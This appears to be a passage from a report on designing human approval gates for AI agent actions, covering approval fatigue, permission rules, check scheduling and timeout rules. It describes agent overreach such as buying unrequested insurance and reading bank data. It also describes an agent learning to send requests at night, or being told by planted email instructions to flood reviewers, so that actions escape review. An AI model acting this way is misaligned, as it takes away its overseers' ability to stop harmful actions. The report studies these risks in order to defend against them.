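A decision request can't fully follow Miller's approach, because the reviewer already sees the agent's proposal. Benk and Miller tested a similar situation in a word-puzzle experiment, where one group received a recommendation along with tools for exploring other interpretations. That group's evidence threshold (the criterion c) was 0.21 lower than that of people without AI help. A recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, so the tools didn't cancel the recommendation's effect. People who explored without a recommendation showed no significant shift in threshold, but they needed 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation.

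### Who writes the alternatives

If people favor what is on the list, whoever writes the list influences the decision. An agent could offer to pay the new account today, pay it tomorrow with a fee, or pay it in two installments. All three are real options, but none of them pays the account on record. The omission needn't be deliberate, since an agent that treats the email about the new account as genuine has no reason to include the old one.

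Courts have ruled on this kind of omission in medicine. Nadine Montgomery, a woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Her doctor hadn't told her of the 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, partly because she believed that women told of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was left severely disabled. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would.

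Applied to a decision request, the test would depend on what a reasonable person in the reviewer's position would want to weigh. Whoever builds the request couldn't leave out the account on record just because the reviewer might prefer it.

The comparison fails in several places. Patients decide about their own bodies and may refuse for any reason, while a reviewer decides about a company's money or a customer's order and has to answer for the result. A doctor owes a legal duty and can be sued, but an agent can't, so any such duty would have to fall on the company that builds or runs it. Consent to an operation is rare enough to justify a long conversation, but a reviewer with forty requests a day can't have one about each request. In McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board (2023), the same court left it to doctors to judge which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of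 medical opinion supports their judgment. Agents have no profession whose standards could be used to check their judgment in the same way.

Software can write many of the alternatives instead, because they follow from the type of action. It can offer to archive files instead of deleting them, to save an email as a draft, or to make a payment from the last account that worked. Every list should include doing nothing. These options resemble Layton's best route of each kind, and they don't depend on the agent's assumptions. The agent can add its own suggestions, labeled as such, since it may produce an option that no template contains. The reviewer also needs a field for writing in another action, because the right one may be missing from both the template and the agent's suggestions.

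### Order, preselected buttons and "always allow"

No answer that lets an action run should be preselected. If the screen opens with "approve" selected, pressing Enter releases the payment, and a reviewer who is typing in another window when the request pops up may approve it by accident. "Approve" and "refuse" should have the same size and prominence, so that the layout doesn't nudge the reviewer toward either one.

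The alternatives should appear in an order that the agent can't choose. Some of the pilots returned to the computer's route after rejecting one other option, which suggests that the plan already on the screen has an advantage even without a highlighted button. Listing the actions from easiest to hardest to undo would put the mildest first, but this favors caution and could cause needless delays. Shuffling the buttons each time would remove any fixed advantage of position, but people who expect "refuse" on the left would sometimes click the wrong one.

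"Always allow" doesn't belong in this row, because it approves every future action of the same kind when the reviewer has looked at only one. Wang and colleagues point out that no principled mechanism narrows an agent's permissions again after such a click. Salerno and colleagues add that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a wish to stop being asked. A reviewer who wants a standing rule can set one on a separate screen that states which actions it covers and when it ends.

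## How do haste and repetition affect the decision?

People who click "always allow" have often answered the same question many times already. Zhong and colleagues report that users switch off a coding agent's approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. People who face that many requests may stop reading them, even if each one is good, and people with only ten seconds left to answer may not read the request at all.

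### What a high approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code accept 93 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone can't prove that reviewers approve requests without reading them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe. A perfect reviewer approves the other 990, a rate of 99 percent. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a rate of 100 percent. One who refuses 30 requests at random has a rate of 97 percent, but will usually catch none of the unsafe ones. To tell these reviewers apart, Anthropic would have to know which requests were unsafe, and a count of clicks doesn't include that. Anthropic concedes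 that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. That rate doesn't settle how carefully they read commands, because people can reject a plan over a matter of taste and get a better one, while rejecting a command mostly delays the work.

A better test is to plant an unsafe request and count how many people catch it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. 13.6 percent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

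This decline is the most direct evidence that repetition weakens the review of agent actions. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result in support of a feature that replaces the prompts, and its article doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start, part of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than from repetition.

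In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused 45 percent of unsafe requests even with the conventional prompt, and Anthropic's testers did far worse. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas the testers saw one planted command in a whole session. The rarity of unsafe requests would be a natural explanation for the gap, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that it was the cause.

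### Do experienced users stop paying attention?

Users also let an agent run without any manual approval more often as they get to know it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions do this in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions.

Users interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, which suggests that they aren't simply growing careless. Users with about 10 sessions interrupt it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users do so in around 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

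This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. A person who approves each step has little need to interrupt, so interruptions could increase just because the prompts are gone. Anthropic had its own model sort the reasons for interrupting. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons is specifically about stopping a dangerous action.

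Watching also works only if the user can still reverse the action. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. For the rest, stepping in afterwards may be good enough. But if nobody can recover a payment, the gate has to stop it before it goes through.

### Habituation

Researchers studied how people respond to repeated warnings long before AI agents began asking for permission. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-week field experiment in which people heeded privacy warnings less and less as they installed apps on their mobile devices. This weakening response to something familiar, called habituation, was much slower in people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. In a second experiment, which used brain scans and eye tracking over five workdays,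 attention to warnings fell with repetition but partly recovered between days.

Designers can make different decision requests look different, but they can't change the layout freely, because a reviewer who has to search for the amount or the "refuse" button will make other mistakes. A request that opens with "the company has never paid this account" stands out from one about a large deletion, but two requests that both open with "Claude wants to run a command" look the same.

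Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that fatigue is not the only problem. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when most needed. An agent's user also has to judge every step the agent takes while wanting the task finished. The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and many of the studies it cites concern chatbots, essay writing or older kinds of automation. It therefore gives a reason to expect reviewers to get worse over the long term, but no estimate of how much.

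They also warn that weak oversight could affect the training of later models. If a developer treated every approval as evidence of a good action, the approvals that people gave without reading would teach the next agent to propose similar actions.

### Fewer prompts, weaker protection

If too many prompts wear people out, one remedy is to settle some of the answers in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, as it sorted an inbox, got the user to the airport and finalized the plans for a trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as adding $12 travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

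Yan compared three permission designs. In the first group, participants decided on every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions first, let 8 run, and passed the other 10, including all the overreaching actions, to the participant. In the third, participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

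| | Asked every time | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking every time (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for the action and the order of presentation. They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in every group completed nearly all the necessary actions.

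The rules didn't clearly save time either. Setting them took about half a minute, which offset much of the time participants saved by seeing fewer prompts. After adjustment, the rules saved 12.9 seconds compared with asking every time, but the interval ran from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Yan expects the balance to improve over longer use, since people set the rules once and skip prompts every day.

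The rules protected so little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking any legitimate actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private data too. This was reasonable because they didn't know which actions were coming, but they mostly said yes when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

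People who set rules approved 66.8 percent of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that decided everything. This difference does not show that setting rules makes people more careless at the prompt, because the two percentages cover different sets of decisions. Participants in the other groups saw all seven overreach actions, while those in the rules group saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. The rules group's count therefore omits 31 likely refusals across the four categories, where people had chosen "never", and 15 likely approvals, where they had chosen "allow".

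In Yan's published counts, the 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions and answered prompts about 199 of them. Even if they would have refused the other 46, their approval rate would have been 54 percent (133 of 245), so the missing decisions can explain only about half of the gap. The rest could come from any other difference between the designs. People who had just set rules may have felt protected by them, or "ask" may have led them to think like someone who grants permission. Yan can't identify the cause. Assignment also wasn't fully random, because Yan later added participants only to the rules group, although the original random sample gave a similar result.

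Fatigue doesn't explain the pattern well, because the group with the most prompts approved the least overreach and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Even without fatigue, participants who decided on every action spent only about 8 seconds on each, half the median time that Hossain's volunteers took with a conventional prompt.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes from the participants' point of view. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which wasn't part of the task but does little harm. More troubling are the approvals that went against answers participants had given about similar actions before the simulated day. In the rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned an action that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or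 they may have given in because the assistant was asking politely and nothing real was at stake.

Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a designer who asks users whether they feel in control would not notice that one design lets more overreach through.

Yan suggests showing people, before they choose an "ask" rule, which actions it would send back to them. The software could also propose narrower rules. For example, after the user has approved several messages to one recipient, it could offer to allow further messages to that recipient. But these approvals may be habit, as Salerno and colleagues warn, so asking the user to confirm the new rule helps only if he reads that question more carefully than the earlier ones.

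### Choosing when to ask

Another way to reduce requests is to place them where they save the most work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how to do this for long tasks made up of many similar steps. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents and repeatedly saw the same sequence. Users check whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, they go back through the steps to find the first error, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while it redoes the work from there.

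Checking after every step wastes time on confirmations. Checking only at the end risks a long search and a lot of repeated work, because an early error spoils everything that follows. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate the expected time from the last checked step, i, if the next check comes after step j. When every step takes equally long, their formula is:

T[i, j] = t_confirm + P × V[j] + Σ F(m) × ((m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V[m − 1])

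P is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all right. V[j] is the expected time to finish the task after step j if all later checks are in the best places. The sum covers each step m that could contain the first error, and F(m) is the probability that it does. In each case, the user inspects the steps up to m and corrects the error, the agent redoes steps m to j, and the process continues from the last good step. A program works backward from the end of the task and, for each starting point, picks the j with the lowest expected time.

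A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Take a task of 10 steps, with 10 seconds for a confirmation, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one. These are the times that Zhou and colleagues use in a simulation of image editing. Assume also that the agent makes no further errors in the steps it redoes, and leave out the time for explaining the correction:

| When the user checks | Expected time if each step is 90% reliable | Expected time if each step is 99% reliable |
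|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 60 s | 17 s |
| After step 5 and at the end | 53 s | 24 s |
| After every step | 113 s | 101 s |

One check in the middle is worthwhile at 90 percent reliability but not at 99 percent. Under the full model, a 16-step task should likewise have fewer checks as reliability rises, with a check after nearly every step when reliability is 70 percent or lower and a single check at the end when it reaches 99 percent.

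Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average task time by 13.54 percent, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people (81 percent) preferred it. It shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when the error came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Each confirmation also took 38 percent less time, because people had fewer steps to think about.

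The experiment with people shows that more than one check works better than a single check at the end, which was the baseline, but not that people catch more errors when they get fewer requests. Six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one.

The model also minimizes time without accounting for harm. Its checks come after the agent has acted, which is fine for a shopping cart that the user can still change but useless for a payment that has already gone out. It also schedules the fewest checks when the agent is most reliable, whatever is at stake. Suppose the €4,800 payment to the supplier has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and nobody could recover the money. The expected loss is €48, far more than ten seconds of a reviewer's time is worth. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6 percent of bad payments, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous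 commands, would save an average of about €6.50 per payment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose adding factors other than time to the formula and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

### What time pressure does

A single request can also hurry a reviewer. The closest historical parallel is "management by consent" in aviation, where automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the pilot agrees. *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew eight simulated descents in a Boeing 757 while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction had incompatible goals, and in others, the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

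The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation carried out the instruction wrongly, and were most likely to miss the problem when the automation did more than they expected. The equivalent in a decision request would be overreach by the agent. These pilots were trained professionals who knew the system well, so inexperienced users of an agent are unlikely to do better in a hurry.

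One reason may be anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats an AI system's recommendation as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. In its experiments, participants moved further from the anchor when they had more time. Since people can't spend longer on every decision, Rastogi and colleagues then gave them more time for cases where the AI system had low confidence. Together with an explanation, this improved decisions when the system was both unsure and wrong. It wouldn't help with an agent that is confident and wrong, such as one that has mistaken a fraudster's account number for the supplier's.

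Time pressure also changes which forms of AI assistance help. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with different forms of assistance. Some forms were more useful under time pressure than without it, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from those who didn't. A screen that does well in an unhurried test may therefore do worse when people are rushed at work. This caution applies to the Cumulative Consent Ledger because its reviewers had no deadline and took a median of 33 seconds per decision.

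None of these experiments involved paused agent actions, so they don't show how many seconds a reviewer needs. They do give reason to avoid setting the same deadline for every request. A request with missing evidence or a new recipient needs more time than a routine one, and a reviewer with a queue of requests has less time for each than its deadline allows.

### When almost every request is safe

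When unsafe requests are rare, most of the requests that even a careful, unhurried reviewer refuses can be legitimate. With the ledger, reviewers refused 75.8 percent of unsafe requests and 14.2 percent of legitimate ones. Suppose they kept those rates at work, where only 1 percent of requests are unsafe. Out of 10,000 requests, they would refuse about 76 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 1,406 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Only about 5 percent of those 1,482 refusals would be correct.

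| Share of requests that are unsafe | Share of refusals that are correct | Share of approved requests that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 22% |
| 10% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 5.1% | 0.28% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

When 1 in 100 requests is unsafe, the reviewer's refusals still reduce the share of unsafe actions among those that run to about 1 in 350. But for each unsafe action he stops, he holds up more than 18 legitimate ones, and colleagues complain about those. He will probably start refusing fewer requests and so miss more of the unsafe ones.

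Better information alone doesn't make most refusals correct when unsafe requests are rare. With the conventional prompt, reviewers refused 45.0 percent of unsafe requests and 8.3 percent of legitimate ones. If 1 percent of requests are unsafe, about 5 percent of refusals would be correct, roughly the same share as with the ledger. Reviewers using the ledger stop more unsafe actions, but their needless refusals rise in proportion. For half of refusals to be correct at that 1 percent rate, reviewers who catch 75.8 percent of unsafe requests could refuse no more than about 0.8 percent of legitimate ones.

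Software can get closer to that. In an early test by Anthropic, its automatic reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. If 1 percent of calls were unsafe, about two thirds of its blocks would be correct. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two different sets of actions, one of them very small. The calculation for human reviewers is also rough, because people who rarely see an unsafe request may refuse less often.

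Reviewers can also avoid some needless refusals by asking for more information, which only delays a legitimate payment.

### Fewer requests

Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with review by a model. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. A quick filter checks each action that Claude Code's fixed rules don't already allow, and a slower check examines only the actions the filter flags. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision. If they block three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

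In the test with planted commands, this reviewer blocked 89 percent of the commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. Of the 116 commands it let through, testers refused only 6. A tired person checking commands after the model would have caught almost nothing more, though a person who saw only the doubtful cases might have looked harder. Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves and another model graded the sessions.

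In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in the early test, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Such cases should go to a reviewer because they depend on what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

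Removing the safe requests doesn't ensure that people will judge the rest well. In Yan's model-review group, 7 of the 10 actions that reached participants were overreach, and participants still approved 46.1 percent of the overreaching actions. They might have done better if the screen had explained what the model was unsure about, but Yan gave every group the same neutral description.

### Slowing the reviewer down

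For the requests that remain, designers can make it harder to answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such measures, called cognitive forcing, with AI advice: people had to decide before they saw the advice, wait for it to appear, or click to get it. Taken together, the measures reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation right away. They didn't eliminate the problem, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

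An enforced pause is the easiest of these to build, since the software only has to keep the "approve" button inactive. A ten-second pause on each of 200 prompts adds 33 minutes to a session. Pausing only on irreversible actions would add about 16 seconds if they make up the 0.8 percent that Anthropic estimated. A pause gives a rushed reviewer time to read carefully, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has stopped caring, and either may spend it looking at another window.

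Asking the reviewer to give reasons demands more of him. According to a summary on the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that people give their reasons, assumptions or line of thought before approving, though not for minor decisions. Reviewers would soon answer a general question like "Why are you approving this?" with "looks fine". A specific question is harder to brush off. For the €4,800 payment, the request could include the question "How do you know that this account belongs to the supplier?", and the reviewer would notice that he doesn't know.

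Software can also ask the reviewer to decide before showing him the agent's proposal. For the customer with two lamp orders, it could show the employee both orders and her message, and ask which order is the duplicate. If he picks order 123 and the agent has proposed canceling 124, the software stops the action, even if nobody suspected a mistake. This adapts the decide-first condition from Buçinca's experiment to held actions, where nobody seems to have tested it. It works only when the request has few possible targets, and reviewers would find it too tedious to do forty times a day.

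Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations rotate reviewers, train them to recognize their own fatigue and give them practice at the underlying job. A company could also plant harmless test requests, as Anthropic's vendor did, and measure how many its reviewers catch, which the approval rate can't show. The tests would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking on days when every real request is safe. Too many tests would make reviewers less attentive, since each one is another request to answer.

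## What should happen when nobody answers in time?

Some requests get no answer because the reviewer is asleep, at lunch or still busy with earlier requests. Whoever writes the timeout rule decides in advance whether it is worse to run an action the reviewer would have refused or to drop one the reviewer would have approved.

### Why a hold needs a deadline

Holding an action until somebody answers prevents it from running without consent, but the rest of the task may depend on that action and have to wait too. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for developers, lists approvals without timeouts as a common mistake because the agent stalls for as long as the reviewer is away.

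*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and continues with other work until the software notifies it of the decision. A held payment, for example, no longer blocks the whole session, but the payment and everything that depends on it still wait.

A waiting run can also hold things that other people need. If an agent has reserved the last lamp in the warehouse for an order that awaits approval, no other customer can buy it. Waiting needn't use much computing power. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, sample code from a company whose software keeps long-running programs alive, can wait for days without using any. Other setups may have an unintended deadline. On one AWS service, a program that waits in the wrong way stops responding to health checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes.

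Old requests also delay new ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output with limited staff, applies Little's law from queueing theory, under which the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviews are completed. A reviewer who clears 12 requests an hour and has 60 waiting will reach a new one after about five hours. Many of the 60 may no longer matter, because someone has paid the invoice by hand or the meeting has already happened, but the reviewer has to open each one to find out.

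A deadline removes these leftover requests, but software can remove some of them earlier. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that ask one person for missing information. In the model, an agent's question disappears once the agent finds the answer elsewhere. A gate could likewise withdraw a request when the task no longer needs the action.

### Five timeout rules

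| Timeout rule | What the gate does at the deadline | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Drops the call and tells the agent that nobody answered | Irreversible actions that the agent can propose again later | Useful actions don't happen when reviewers are busy |
| Run the action | Releases the call unless the reviewer has objected | Actions where a mistake costs little and a delay costs a lot | An absent reviewer has the same effect as one who agrees |
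| Pass to another reviewer | Sends the request on with a new deadline | Actions that would be costly to run wrongly and costly to drop | The second reviewer may be absent too |
| Take a smaller safe step | Runs a milder action that somebody approved in advance | Cases where a reversible step keeps the options open | Somebody has to define the step beforehand |
| Keep waiting | Leaves the action on hold | Actions that nothing else depends on and that tie up no resources | The request can go stale without anyone noticing |

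The smaller step is useful when running the action and refusing it could both do harm. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide rules on agents, names permanently blocking a bank account as an action that needs approval. If the request expires overnight, refusing the block could let a thief empty the account, and applying it could lock an innocent customer out for good. A temporary freeze would protect the money until morning. A person should approve this step when setting the rule, and the agent shouldn't be able to invent it at the deadline.

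Another kind of smaller step gives the person more time to answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software agents that represented researchers at the University of Southern California. Each agent rescheduled its user's meetings and ordered meals, but often couldn't reach the user. At first, the agents committed to either asking and waiting or deciding alone. This failed badly in group work, where an unanswered question can hold up everyone else. The agents were then changed to plan a sequence of steps. An agent could ask its user and, if no answer came, tell the others that the meeting would start late, then try again. The delay inconvenienced people, but it gave the user more time to reply. With the supplier's invoice, the agent could ask the supplier for another day.

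A designer can chain the rules in the same way, starting with a second reviewer, then a smaller step, then refusal. The last rule has to work with nobody present.

The gate also needs a rule for late answers. If the reviewer presses "approve" a minute after the deadline, the agent may already have done something else. Temporal's sample accepts a decision only if its identifier matches the pending request, so an answer to an earlier request has no effect. The screen should show that the request has expired and offer to open a new one. Otherwise, the reviewer may think the payment to the supplier went through.

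### Consent and veto

A timeout rule that runs the action unless the reviewer objects gives him a veto window. The idea goes back to research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used a shorter version of the list, which later work often reproduces. Three of its levels describe the choices for a held action:

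- At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6, the person has a restricted time to veto before the computer acts automatically.
- At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person.

Aviation researchers call level 5 management by consent. Under management by exception, the automation can start actions on its own and the person steps in when necessary. The screens for levels 5 and 6 could show the same facts and buttons. The levels differ only when the reviewer does nothing, in which case a level 5 action is dropped or stays on hold, while a level 6 action runs when the veto window ends.

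Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, note that the short version of the list lost some of the original meaning. In the 1978 table, the computer at level 6 "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". In the later version, the human gets "a restricted time to veto". A ten-second window fits the later wording but hardly the original. They add that the original wording implies that a person is watching the computer as it works. They also note that the table applied to a single decision, so it doesn't require an agent to operate at one level for everything it does.

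Even a person who is watching may find it hard to object. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system in which aircraft choose their own routes and air traffic controllers step in only for exceptions. They showed four controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot a radar picture in which one aircraft had lost radio contact near two crossing streams of traffic. The group considered taking control of all incoming aircraft, then only the nearest ones, then just issuing a warning, but found a problem with each option and left the matter to the pilots. They had too little evidence to justify stepping in early, and by the time they had enough, there would have been little left to do.

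This was a small, exploratory study, and stopping one payment is much simpler than rearranging air traffic. But a reviewer with a veto window faces a similar imbalance, because he needs a reason to object but not to stay silent. Requiring consent reverses that imbalance, so an action can't go ahead just because the reviewer is absent. It doesn't protect against an inattentive reviewer, though. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study worked under management by consent and still let faulty actions through.

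### When running on silence costs less

A simple comparison shows which mistake costs more on average. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, H the harm if a wrong action runs, and D the loss if a right action is not done. If the gate runs the action on silence, the expected loss is p × H. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − p) × D, because only the refusal of a right action costs anything. Running on silence is therefore better than refusing only if

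p × H < (1 − p) × D

Suppose a shop's agent wants to reorder stock, and 2 percent of such orders are wrong. If a right order doesn't go out, the shop loses €400 in sales. The harm from a wrong order depends on whether the supplier takes goods back:

| Terms of the order | H | Expected loss if it runs | Expected loss if the gate refuses | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No returns | €50,000 | €1,000 | €392 | Refuse |
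| Returns for a fee | €2,000 | €40 | €392 | Run |

The two rules cost the same when H is €19,600. The type of action, its chance of being wrong and the cost of a missed order are the same in both rows, so a single rule for "stock orders" would be wrong for one of the rows.

Often nobody knows p, but running is better whenever p is below D ÷ (D + H). This threshold is 0.8 percent for the order without returns and 16.7 percent for the order with returns. Someone who knows the shop can probably judge whether its agent's error rate is above or below 16.7 percent, even without an exact figure.

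D and H are also easy to misjudge. D is often smaller than it looks, because the agent can propose a refused order again the next morning, and the shop then loses only a night's sales. For urgent work, D grows with every hour that nobody answers. H should include the cost of cleaning up, which may exceed the price of the goods. The comparison also treats a 2 percent chance of losing €50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of €1,000. A small shop should not treat them as equivalent if it couldn't survive the larger loss.

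When refusing is the riskier choice, as with the server that has run out of disk space, D may be far larger than H. A smaller step or a second reviewer is then usually better than either simple rule. If no smaller step or second reviewer is available, the formula can favor running even a fairly serious action.

### Does silence change the odds?

In this comparison, p must be the probability that an unanswered action is wrong. It equals the probability for all held actions only if whether the reviewer answers is unrelated to whether the action is right, for example when the reviewer's phone was off.

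Silence may be a bad sign. A reviewer approves an ordinary order in seconds but puts a puzzling one aside until he can ask someone, so the puzzling ones expire more often. If s_wrong is the chance that a wrong action gets no answer and s_right the chance that a right one gets none, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

p′ = p × s_wrong ÷ (p × s_wrong + (1 − p) × s_right)

Suppose 60 percent of wrong orders expire, but only 20 percent of right ones. If 2 percent of all orders are wrong (p), then 5.8 percent of expired orders are wrong (p′). For an order with an H of €10,000, this increase makes refusing cheaper than running. At 2 percent, the expected cost is €200 for running the order and €392 for refusing it. At 5.8 percent, it is €577 for running and €377 for refusing.

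Silence can also be a mildly good sign under a veto window, because a reviewer who looks and finds nothing wrong does nothing, but how good a sign depends on how often he looks. Hossain's ledger group refused 75.8 percent of unsafe requests and 14.2 percent of legitimate ones. If a reviewer objects at those rates and sees half of the requests in time, the chance that an unanswered action is wrong falls only from 2 percent to about 1.3 percent. If he sees none of them, it stays at 2 percent.

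No study seems to have measured these rates for agents' requests. An organization could measure them by having someone review a sample of expired requests without time pressure and count how many were wrong. Until it does, it has no good reason to treat silence as agreement.

### Why the agent must not set the clock

If silence means refusal, an agent that asks at a bad time mostly delays its own work. If the action goes ahead unless someone objects within a veto window, the timing can determine whether anyone is able to object. For example, if the agent asks about a payment at 3 a.m. with a ten-minute window, the payment goes through while the reviewer is asleep.

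Even an agent that isn't trying to evade review can make its requests less likely to be answered. If developers train it on which tasks it completes, it may learn that requests sent at night go through more often. Instructions planted in an email could also tell it to wait until the evening, or to send forty trivial requests before the one that matters. Because the agent's behavior then helps cause the silence, p′ may be far higher than any average from past requests.

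The gate should base the deadline on the type of action, the time by which it must happen and the reviewer's working hours. A four-hour deadline that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday expires before anyone is back at work. If the agent reports a time limit, such as an invoice's due date, the request can show it as the agent's claim, but the gate shouldn't automatically shorten the deadline in response.

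Some designs use the agent's own confidence to help decide when it should ask a person. In *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, an agent asks for help when its confidence in the next step falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when it is stuck. It makes sense to ask an additional question when confidence is low, but an agent may be confident and wrong, so high confidence is a poor reason to skip a question. *A2H* limits this risk by marking irreversible actions in advance as needing approval.

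Arcjet and AWS give developers similar advice. *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions*, a guide from the security company Arcjet, recommends selecting actions for review by their consequences rather than by the model's confidence. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision on risk, because untrusted text that misleads the agent could also mislead a model that reads it to judge risk.

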